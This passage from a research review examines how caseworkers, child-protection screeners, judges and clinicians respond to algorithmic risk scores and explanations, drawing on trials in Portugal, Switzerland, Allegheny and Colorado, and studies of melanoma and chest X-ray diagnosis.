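Most of the extra loss came from counsellors who lowered the rating. Among those who kept it, the extra loss was about 5 points and could be due to chance.

These rows are weaker evidence than the overall losses of 3.5 and 14 points, because the explanations may have affected which ratings the counsellors chose to change. One sign of this is that when the list did not include college education, the overall loss of 3.5 points was larger than the loss in either matching row. That could happen if counsellors who saw explanations lowered more ratings, since lowered ratings were much less accurate than kept ones in both groups.

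Wrongly lowering a risk rating may also do more harm than wrongly keeping it. The jobseeker may lose support that could have shortened a year of unemployment, whereas keeping the rating may only waste a training place.

### More confidence when the reasons look familiar

Counsellors who kept the high rating felt surer of it when the explanation listed college education, even though their decisions were, if anything, less accurate. Counsellors who lowered the rating after seeing an explanation felt slightly less sure than those who lowered it without one, so they had some sense that these overrides were doubtful. All these differences are small on a five-point scale.

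In a companion paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) looked at confidence across all the ratings. They identified the seven characteristics that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings, such as age and the social integration subsidy, and counted how many appeared in each explanation. The effect of explanations on confidence was 0.28 points more favourable when four or more appeared than when none did. They call this confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

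However, most of that gap comes from a fall in confidence. In the paper's regression, explanations with none of the seven characteristics lowered counsellors' confidence by 0.25 points, while explanations with four or more raised it by only 0.03. The paper's overlap count also treats a feature as a match whether the screen gives it as a reason for higher or lower risk, so counsellors may have disagreed with some of the reasons counted as matches.

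### Six centres and one disputed feature

The experiment covered thousands of decisions but randomised only six centres, and there are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six. Even if the actual choice produced the biggest loss of the 20, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The paper reports a probability of less than one in a thousand that the 10.4-point loss would arise by chance, apparently because the calculation treats every decision as independent.

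Differences between the centres are still less likely to explain that loss than the 3.5-point one. If the centres with explanations had weaker counsellors, they would do worse whether or not college education was on the list, and comparing the two kinds of case would cancel this out. The comparison wouldn't cancel out a local difference that affected only graduates, such as a shortage of graduate jobs near one of the centres. The two groups of counsellors were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, but differed in how many job seekers they saw each month.

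The pandemic began during the trial, and final ratings in these high-risk cases were about 8 points more accurate in 2020 than in late 2019, presumably because fewer people found work. A counsellor who lowered a graduate's rating in February 2020 may have made a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong because of the lockdowns. Both groups faced the same job market, but it would have made whichever group lowered more ratings look less accurate by comparison. The ratings can also change the outcomes that researchers use to judge them. If a high rating brings extra help and the help works, the rating counts as wrong.

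The overrides also may not reflect counsellors' beliefs about risk. A counsellor might agree that a graduate could be out of work for a long time, but lower her rating because the graduate doesn't need the available training. And because the study had only one disputed feature, it can't separate the effect of disagreement from anything else peculiar to college education. A stronger test would collect counsellors' views beforehand and compare several disputed features with several undisputed ones.

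In an earlier paper from the project, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (2021), Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues found that explanations slightly raised confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. Bell and colleagues describe the same study as finding a "somewhat negative effect" on quality, though Andrew Bell is an author of both papers. The negligible effect and the larger one reported later could both be right. The six centres handled about 45,000 registrations during the trial, so perhaps an eighth were high-risk cases, and a loss of 6 points in those cases would lower overall accuracy by less than one point. The 2021 paper also probably predates the outcome data of December 2021.

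### Why seeing the disagreement might not help

Wan and colleagues argue that an explanation draws attention to a disagreement without resolving it. The counsellor learns that college education raised the score but not why, or whether the reason applies to this job seeker. The argument fits the results, but the researchers didn't measure what counsellors paid attention to, so it remains a hypothesis.

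SHAP is poorly suited to settling such a disagreement. It describes how the model calculated a score, and Wan and colleagues warn in the companion paper that people easily mistake this for what causes unemployment. They also point out that adding a closely related input can change the SHAP values of the others. College education could therefore drop off the list of six because the developers added another input about qualifications, even if graduates fared no differently in the job market.

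The researchers recommend telling counsellors how the model was trained and why graduates might be at higher risk, and helping the model's designers understand what counsellors believe. They also want a way for the two sides to weigh their evidence against each other's, and feedback on which of them was right. The counsellors in the trial got no such feedback, so one who lowered every graduate's rating would never have learned how many of those graduates were still unemployed a year later. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a disagreement when they can't learn from it, and it didn't test any of the proposed remedies.

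### When a disagreement could improve decisions

Wan and colleagues accept that the same kind of conflict could improve decisions if the counsellors knew something useful that the model didn't, as has happened with some overrides in child protection. They say an organisation can't know in advance which effect it will get. But it may be able to make a reasonable guess. A counsellor's general belief about graduates is unlikely to add much, because the model already used education as an input. A fact about one job seeker, such as a newly signed contract for a job starting next month, is more likely to help.

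Counsellors do seem to have information that risk scores miss. Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues described an early version of the Portuguese tool in *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment* (2018). Counsellors told them that a person's motivation strongly influenced their decisions. The agency's records didn't include motivation, so the researchers used people's past reasons for leaving the register as a rough substitute. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn found in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (2024) that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable private information about job prospects that the risk score missed.

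Even the belief about graduates may have had some value. In the study, when counsellors saw no explanations, the ratings they lowered were 43 percentage points less accurate than the ones they kept in ordinary cases, but only 16 points less accurate in cases where an explanation would have listed college education. With explanations, the gap in the college cases grew to about 28 points. Suppose, for illustration, that counsellors without explanations were right 70% of the time when they kept the high rating in a college case. They would have been right 54% of the time when they lowered it, so their overrides would have done slightly more good than harm. With explanations, they would have been right only 35% of the time when they lowered it, and their overrides would have done more harm than good.

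### What counsellors do with a score

Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and colleagues found that some Portuguese counsellors didn't understand the risk report they already had and ignored it. This was one reason for adding SHAP.

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studied 130,705 decisions made by 892 Swedish caseworkers in 2022. The caseworkers saw a recommendation to send someone to a support programme or leave them to search alone, but no score or reasons. A good assignment leaves people to search alone if they can manage, so Rambjer measured how many of those left to search alone found work. The share was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the caseworkers had always followed the algorithm, and only 20% of caseworkers outperformed it. But when caseworkers gave good job prospects as their reason for overriding the algorithm, they chose better than chance. Rambjer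 concludes that many of the other overrides probably served aims besides predicting who would find work. A research project described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* similarly concluded that getting a job isn't the only relevant goal for unemployed people.

A Swiss experiment shows why the accuracy of a rating is not all that matters. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed a trial in the canton of Fribourg in 2013–14. In it, 86 caseworkers first estimated how long each of 3,183 job seekers would be unemployed, then saw an algorithm's prediction, without reasons, for a random half of their own cases. This design avoids relying on a comparison of a few job centres, and it records the caseworkers' beliefs directly. Both the caseworkers and the algorithm forecast badly. The caseworkers'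 estimates explained 3.3% of the variation in time out of work and the algorithm's predictions less than 1%, though about 60% of the algorithm's predictions would have moved the caseworker's estimate in the right direction.

The employment service wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. But when caseworkers saw predictions, they held more early follow-up meetings with people who were expected to find work quickly. They didn't favour these people when they had only their own estimates. Arni and Körtner suggest that the caseworkers were protecting themselves from blame, since a supervisor who sees a prediction of short unemployment may hold the caseworker responsible if the person stays unemployed.

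## Child-protection workers deciding which reports to investigate

When the Portuguese counsellors overrode a risk score, they often made their decisions less accurate. Overrides by child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have worked better, probably because the workers had information about individual families that the model lacked.

Child-protection workers called screeners answer a hotline for teachers, relatives and others who suspect child abuse or neglect. After each report, or referral, a screener recommends whether to screen the family in, which sends a caseworker to the home, or to screen it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. Wrongly screening a family out can leave a child in danger, and wrongly screening one in puts the family through an intrusive investigation. Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 and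 says one aim of the tool is to reduce both mistakes (Allegheny County, 2024).

### What screeners see and what they can override

The tool draws on county records about everyone named in a referral, including earlier referrals, criminal history and mental health treatment. At launch, one of its two models estimated the chance that the authorities would place a child outside the home, and the other estimated the chance of a further referral. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score for any child in the family. If a child scored 17 for placement and 15 for a further referral, the screener saw only the 17.

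The screen shows no reasons for the score, but screeners have heard the caller's account and can look up the family's records themselves. They can disregard most scores without asking anyone. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the referral as a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor can still approve screening it out.

### The software fault

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with several earlier referrals might have appeared to have none. The fault created an experiment that no ethics board would have approved. Most of the scores on screen were still correct or close to correct, but some were badly wrong, and the screeners didn't know it.

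*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers screened in (sent for investigation) almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, they screened in 66% of all referrals marked mandatory, but 57% of those that the fault had marked by mistake.

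These figures don't prove that anyone spotted an error, because workers who never looked at the score and relied on what they knew about the family would produce much the same pattern. But the workers can't all have ignored the tool, because after its launch they screened in 71% of the referrals that qualified for the mandatory mark, compared with 58% of similar referrals before it.

The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalysed the episode in a 2022 paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They point out that the fault didn't affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low tended to be in more danger than other families with the same correct score. Screeners may therefore have been responding to other signs of danger, such as the caller's account, without suspecting that the score was wrong, though the result for a child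 at risk is the same either way.

In the reanalysis, however, workers screened in families wrongly given the mandatory mark more often than similar families with no mark, and investigators less often found that the wrongly marked families needed services. This suggests some automation bias, although there were only 41 such referrals and neither difference met the paper's strict standard of significance. It is compatible with the earlier finding, because workers could have followed wrong marks less often than correct ones and still have screened in some families only because of the mark.

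De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation could have helped or hurt. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, for instance by showing no earlier referrals for a family whose file contained many. Or screeners might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file. They also point out that these workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed, and that newer staff might not do as well.

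### Guessing how the tool works

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Four of the screeners were newer staff who had never done the job without the tool.

Workers gave examples of overrides that used information the model lacked. In one case, the score seemed to be high because of a father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative on whom the tool had no data. Workers also discounted repeated referrals that they thought came from separated parents reporting each other during a custody dispute. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a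 blog post on a related study, quotes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the present. All of these judgments concern particular people, unlike the Portuguese counsellors' general belief about graduates, and would be hard to make with a model that uses only counts and categories.

The county told workers little about how the tool calculated its scores because it feared that they would adjust the inputs to get the result they wanted. The workers tried to figure out together how it worked. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising ones, and sometimes ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how the score changed.

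The workers understood much of how the tool scored cases, including that repeated referrals raised the score. But many wrongly thought that larger families always scored higher, although the model gave a negative weight to the number of children. One screener told the researchers that the allegations made no difference to the score, then added new ones to a case and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Experiences like this led some workers to regard the tool as unreliable.

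Mistaken theories about how the model works matter because workers use them to decide when to override its scores. A worker who thinks a score is high only because the family has many children will discount it for a fault the model doesn't have. A basic description of the model's inputs and their weights might prevent this, without an explanation of every case.

Workers also felt pressure to agree with the tool. At monthly meetings, an analytics team discussed how often workers had overridden mandatory screen-ins. Each of these overrides also required a written justification, which workers found tedious. Some said they occasionally followed a score against their own judgment. Override rates in Allegheny therefore partly reflect what workers thought their managers would tolerate.

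### Sibyl and the demand for reasons

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built the kind of explanation that Allegheny's screeners lacked. For *Sibyl*, they worked with 19 child-protection staff in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar 1-to-20 score. In practice sessions with the score alone, teams tended to disregard it when it contradicted their intuition, and one team wished it knew "how we got to the score".

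Sibyl's main screen lists the inputs that raised or lowered the score, with their SHAP values. The researchers labelled these "risk factors" and "protective factors", the screeners' own terms, rather than "positive" and "negative", because a positive contribution in this model means higher risk for the child. Other screens let users change an input to see a new score, or view general information about the model. The researchers dropped a screen of similar past cases because staff feared that it would lead to biased or self-fulfilling decisions. This is a reason to be cautious about the suggestion that similar cases might have served the fraud analysts better.

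Thirteen screeners then used Sibyl on up to seven cases each. The cases combined real descriptions from callers with artificial records. The screeners called the list of factors helpful in 91.8% of 73 case reviews, and called no other screen helpful in more than 21%. They also complained that the list included hundreds of factors that barely affected the score, and that some factors overlapped confusingly, such as a child's age and age group.

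We can't tell from the study whether the explanations improved decisions. Every screener had them, so there was no comparison group, and the records were artificial, so there was no later outcome to check. The fraud analysts had also rated an explanation highly without making measurably better decisions. Sibyl's users most often said they trusted the model because its score agreed with their own view, which is a poor test of whether the score was right.

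### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a later trial in a large Colorado county that measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five workers there meet each weekday morning to discuss new referrals. The tool estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant less than 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Workers knew which kinds of records the tool used but got no reasons for individual scores.

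Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned families to have their scores shown to the teams or hidden. A family kept the same status if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Teams wrote down the score in 73% of the discussions where they could see it, so they consulted it at least that often.

The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the agency doesn't control. They excluded hospital visits in the first 30 days after a referral, because a caseworker's visit may itself send a child to a doctor. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The agency did not investigate more families overall.

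The drop in injury admissions is not significant at the conventional 5% level (p = 0.068). The main result narrowly meets that threshold. Children whose scores were available did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. Using a simple count of the visits instead gives p = 0.10.

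Much of the benefit seems to have gone to a few children in serious danger. In the group without scores, 1.5% of children were among the worst-affected 1% of the whole sample, and access to the score cut that share by about 0.9 percentage points. With roughly 2,300 children in each group, that is about 20 children. The benefit is large if real, but Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison in advance, and a result that depends on 20 children could easily differ in another county.

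The trial compared having a score with having no score, so it did not measure the effect of adding an explanation. It suggests, however, that a score can help professionals even without an explanation.

### How the score could help without workers following it

Teams with access to the score did not investigate high-scoring children any more often than teams without it. This may be because the tool summarised a family's history and ignored the new allegation, which often determines whether workers investigate. A child with a long history can therefore score 19 when the caller has described nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect, while a child with no history can score 1 when the caller has described sexual abuse, which the agency must investigate. Also, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

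But teams with the score chose different children. Because the researchers assigned families at random, both groups should have contained equally vulnerable children. The children whom teams screened out had no investigation to protect them, so their later hospital visits indicate how well the teams had judged the danger. These children did better by 0.06 standard deviations when teams had the score, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Among the children who were investigated, investigators found injuries in about 11% when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't. The investigators normally didn't know the score, so it probably didn't influence what they found.

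Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. They used a language model to sort notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics, then tried to tell from the topics alone whether a team had seen the score. Given one discussion with a score and one without, this method would identify the one with the score about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, so the discussions had changed only slightly.

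They also counted particular words. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention custody or several children (p = 0.059), and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "now" and "prior" (p = 0.039). The researchers think the score spared teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to facts the score did not contain, such as who was now looking after the child and what had changed since the last referral.

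In an invented example, a caller says that a six-year-old has come to school hungry for a week, and the tool gives the child a score of 16. Seeing the score, someone on the team says that there is clearly a history and asks what has changed, whereas without the tool the team might have spent most of its time looking through five old referrals. The grandmother who used to cook has moved out. The team decides to investigate because of the grandmother, who is not in the model's data.

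The word counts only partly support this account. The list of time words includes "history", "past" and "previous", which describe what the score already summarised, so the increase could mean that teams talked more about old referrals. The tool also displayed a separate score for each child, which alone might have led note-takers to mention siblings. The evidence that teams made better choices is stronger than the evidence about how they made them.

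The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". This fits the idea that the score freed up teams' attention. But the trial can't separate the effect of the information in the score from the effect of seeing any number, which might have reminded teams to consider the family's history. A placebo group with random scores could have separated the two, but using random scores in decisions about real children would be hard to justify.

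Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had ignored the workers' views and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured the algorithm. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone under the more realistic assumptions, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore offers some evidence of complementarity, but it does not prove that the teams prevented more harm than the algorithm would have alone.

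### A different response in Northampton County

In a second trial, supervisors followed the score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) tested an algorithmic risk score on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny.

| | Colorado | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams of about five workers | Supervisors |
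| What they decided | Whether to investigate a family | Which cases needed closer scrutiny |
| Response to the highest scores | No more investigations | More services and foster-care placements |
| Response to lower scores | Little change in investigation rates | Little change |
| Later referrals | No clear change | Fewer |
| Injury admissions | 21% fewer | Not among the headline results |

The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups were making different decisions. The Colorado teams had to judge a new allegation, and the score contained no information about it. Such a score measures a family's long-term risk, which matters more to a supervisor deciding which cases deserve more attention. The Colorado agency had also used examples to train its staff not to decide on the score alone. A score may also have less influence on five people who must reach a unanimous decision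 than on one supervisor. The two trials differed in all these ways at once, and nobody has tested the explanations separately.

The outcomes are also hard to compare. Grimon and Mills consider later referrals a noisy measure of harm because they depend on who sees the child and decides to call. In Northampton, the extra foster placements might explain some of the fall in referrals, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people had been reporting. If so, fewer referrals would still be good news for children who needed to leave, but not for any who could safely have stayed. Hospital records from Northampton would help settle the question.

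Risk scores don't always improve decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether people who have just been arrested must pay cash bail or can go free on a signed promise. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw scores for the risk of missing court or committing a new crime, along with a recommendation. Randomisation makes the number of likely offenders about equal in the two groups, so researchers can work out the difference in error rates even though nobody can know whether a person given cash bail would have offended if released without it. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the scores and 69.9% without them, but were no more accurate with them. The recommendations alone were harsher than the judge's decisions and tended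 to be less accurate. These results are interim, but they fit a wider review of research on such tools, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), which concluded that their effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions had so far been modest at most.

### Poverty, race and the choice of what to predict

Critics object that these tools direct the authorities' attention to poor families. People who rely on public services leave more records, and a model can count those records as signs of danger. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, cite a 2021 survey in which 26 American states had considered predictive tools for child welfare and 11 were using them. Illinois and Los Angeles County had already shut theirs down, and Oregon did the same in 2022. Saxena and Guha attribute these shutdowns to worse outcomes for families and greater racial bias.

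The Allegheny data from 2016 and 2017 give this objection some support, at least for the tool on its own. Fogliato and colleagues calculated which referrals the county would have investigated if it had selected those with the highest scores. It would have screened in 65% of referrals from poorer neighbourhoods and 54% of the rest. Workers using the tool screened in 58% and 57%, respectively. The algorithm alone would also have produced a gap of 15 percentage points in screen-in rates between referrals involving Black children and other referrals, compared with 9 points for workers using the tool. The gap was also 9 points before the county introduced the tool, so the workers kept the tool from widening it but did not reduce it.

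Allegheny County changed the model in 2018 and stopped using public welfare records. *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the county's own summary of later research, reports an estimate that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children's removal rates from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points among families the county investigated. This is more favourable than the earlier finding but doesn't contradict it, because it concerns a later decision than the screeners'.

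A second criticism is of using removal from home as the outcome to predict. The authorities decide on removals, and they may remove a child who was safe or leave one who was in danger. A model trained on past removals can therefore learn the agency's habits as well as the danger to children. If high scores then lead to more removals, the model will also seem more accurate than it is. Grimon and Mills checked their tool against hospital records and found that children with higher scores later suffered more harm. This was true across the main racial and income groups, so the score wasn't merely predicting the agency's behaviour. It could still be unfair to families with long records whose circumstances have improved.

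The Colorado trial provides the least evidence about Black children, who made up under 4% of the sample, or about 170 children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, whereas teams with the score investigated both at similar rates. This large difference rests on small groups, some with as few as 23 children. Differences in harm between Black and other children also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in disparities across several disadvantaged groups, which the researchers later traced to an error in how their software ran the test. In Northampton, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

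Both trials can show an agency whether giving its staff a score leads to better results than withholding it, but not whether the agency investigates too many families. Everyone in the trials had already been referred, so the results also can't show whether neighbours and teachers report poor families too readily. Hospital records, which can reveal an injury that an investigation might have prevented, don't capture the distress of a family that was investigated but had done nothing wrong.

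## Doctors given diagnostic and treatment advice with explanations

Unlike the Colorado trial, several medical experiments have measured what explanations add to an AI's advice by giving doctors the same advice with and without them. In most of the diagnostic experiments, explanations raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, and there is little evidence that they helped doctors reject wrong advice.

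### Two melanoma experiments

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in magnified photographs. They first worked alone, then saw an AI's diagnosis, and finally saw its diagnosis with an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and outlined where the AI had found them. The AI diagnosed melanoma only when it detected at least two such features, so the explanation described actual steps in its decision.

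The clinicians' accuracy was 66.2% when they worked alone, 72.3% when they saw the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. (Accuracy here is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that the clinicians classified correctly.) The 0.9-point gain with the explanation could easily be due to chance (p = .34). But the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%.

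The explanations also made the clinicians agree with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, they followed it 63% of the time without explanations and 68% with them. Judging from the overall figures, they followed its correct diagnoses about 80% of the time without explanations and 82% with them. The increase for wrong diagnoses could be due to chance, but there is no sign in these results that explanations helped clinicians tell when the AI was wrong.

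A year later, an overlapping team did find a significant improvement in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, showed 76 dermatologists 16 images each, half of them melanomas. They diagnosed the images with the AI's advice, then again with explanations added, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes.

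| | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone, on test images | 81% | 86.5% |
| Explanation | Every feature the AI detected, including doubtful ones | Only the feature it was most confident about |
| Other tasks for each image | Rating confidence and trust | None |
| Clinicians' accuracy with advice only | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Clinicians' accuracy with advice and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |

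Chanda and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the factors in the first three rows. A better model gives people more reason to follow it, a single confident feature is easier to check than a long list, and clinicians who don't have to fill in ratings can concentrate on the image. All three factors changed at once, so we can't tell from the experiments which one mattered. But a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the gap between the two gains, 0.9 and 2.8 points, could be due to chance.

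The gain in the 2025 study was less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The explanations always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each image twice. The researchers think this is unlikely, because other studies found that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before.

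Among the 25 dermatologists who used the dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with explanations, but the difference was not significant. They agreed with the AI on 342 of 400 images without explanations and 355 with them, while their correct diagnoses rose from 336 to 345. If the AI gave the same diagnoses both times, the gain came from following 11 more of its right answers, which outweighed following two more of its wrong ones.

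The eye-tracking data also gave no sign that explanations made dermatologists look more closely at the AI's mistakes. Dermatologists looked at more places on the screen when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they had explanations. But when the AI was wrong, their eye movements did not differ significantly between the phases with and without explanations.

In both experiments, clinicians given advice and explanations were less accurate than the AI had been on its test images, so neither experiment offers evidence of complementarity.

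### Highlighting an area without naming what is there

Saliency maps leave more for the doctor to work out than the melanoma explanations did. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI advice raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%. These averages aren't broken down by whether the advice was right or wrong, so they don't show whether the map helped anyone catch a mistake.

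Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations that used similar cases or recognised medical features were associated with better decisions in several studies. Saliency maps and similar explanations more often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile", and many of the studies lack a fair comparison, so the pattern justifies further testing of explanations based on medical features but does not prove that they work.

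### A model built to be biased

Regulators and researchers have hoped that explanations would expose models that rely on the wrong information. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of an intensive care model that relied heavily on priests' visits to predict which patients would soon die. Anyone who saw that input listed would realise that the model could fail if visiting habits changed.

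In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice something similar in practice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) had contributed.

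Each clinician was to judge two cases without AI, then six with it, and a ninth with advice from an imaginary colleague. For three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from an ordinary, reasonably accurate model. For the other three, they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

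The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heatmaps, a type of saliency map, laid over the X-rays, and 231 to see the predictions alone. With the ordinary model, the heatmap highlighted relevant parts of the lungs. With the model that relied on age, it highlighted features such as low bone density, which are related to age but not to pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected people to stop relying on the model.

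Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgments. The table shows how much their accuracy changed from that level, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgments with the biased model, three for each patient, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. The heatmaps reduced that loss by 2.3 points, or about one mistake for every five clinicians. This reduction was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have slightly increased the loss or removed more than half of it. Even at the favourable end of the range in the table, clinicians with heatmaps did almost 5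 points worse than without any AI.

The gain from heatmaps with the ordinary model is just as uncertain. The two groups differed by only 1.5 points, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily.

The Hospitalist reports that most of the damage from the biased predictions came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more conditions that patients did not have. A false diagnosis of pneumonia could lead to unnecessary antibiotics and delay treatment of the real problem.

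Clinicians could benefit from the heatmap only if they recognised that the highlighted area was irrelevant and then concluded that the prediction was probably unreliable. Many participants may have lacked the knowledge for the second step. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased. Someone who assumes that the model is sound might take a highlighted bone as a clue that only the AI could detect. With a plain warning that the model is unreliable for patients over 80, clinicians would not have to work this out from the heatmap.

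The experiment has other limitations. It was an online survey with no patients at risk, and the participants were relatively young, with a median age of 34. They also weren't radiologists, who might have found the heatmaps more useful. Participants always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected comparisons with the 73.0% baseline, though not the comparison between the two randomised groups.

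The result also doesn't rule out using heatmaps to find biased models before a hospital installs them. A developer can look at hundreds of X-rays and notice that the model keeps highlighting bone, while a doctor sees one patient at a time and has other things to think about. Jabbour recommends checking models carefully for bias before deployment.

### Studies in which the advice is always right

Some experiments include only correct advice, so they can't show how explanations affect responses to wrong advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a correct diagnosis. Some of the X-rays had markings that showed where the problem was. The researchers also varied whether they attributed the advice to an AI or to a human radiologist.

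Markings on the X-rays improved the diagnoses of emergency and internal medicine doctors by 5.7% (p = .042) and those of radiologists by 3.4% (p = .12). The paper concludes that non-specialists benefited, but the gap between the two groups is small, and the result for radiologists doesn't show that markings failed to help them. The analysis also left out the only healthy patient, because a normal X-ray has nothing to mark, so it can't show whether markings would lead doctors to see disease where there is none.

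In this design, doctors who copied the advice every time would get a perfect score, so anything that makes them more compliant will look like an improvement. Suppose markings lead doctors to accept five more of every 100 recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. If all the advice is correct, accuracy rises by 5 points. If the AI is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, four of the extra acceptances are right and one is wrong, so accuracy rises by 3 points. If it is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change. The study by Jabbour and colleagues could detect harm from accepting wrong advice because it included a model that was often wrong.

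Experiments that give only correct advice are still useful for studying underreliance, and they can be kept short. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice to keep its experiment short. The paper acknowledges that real algorithms make errors and that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

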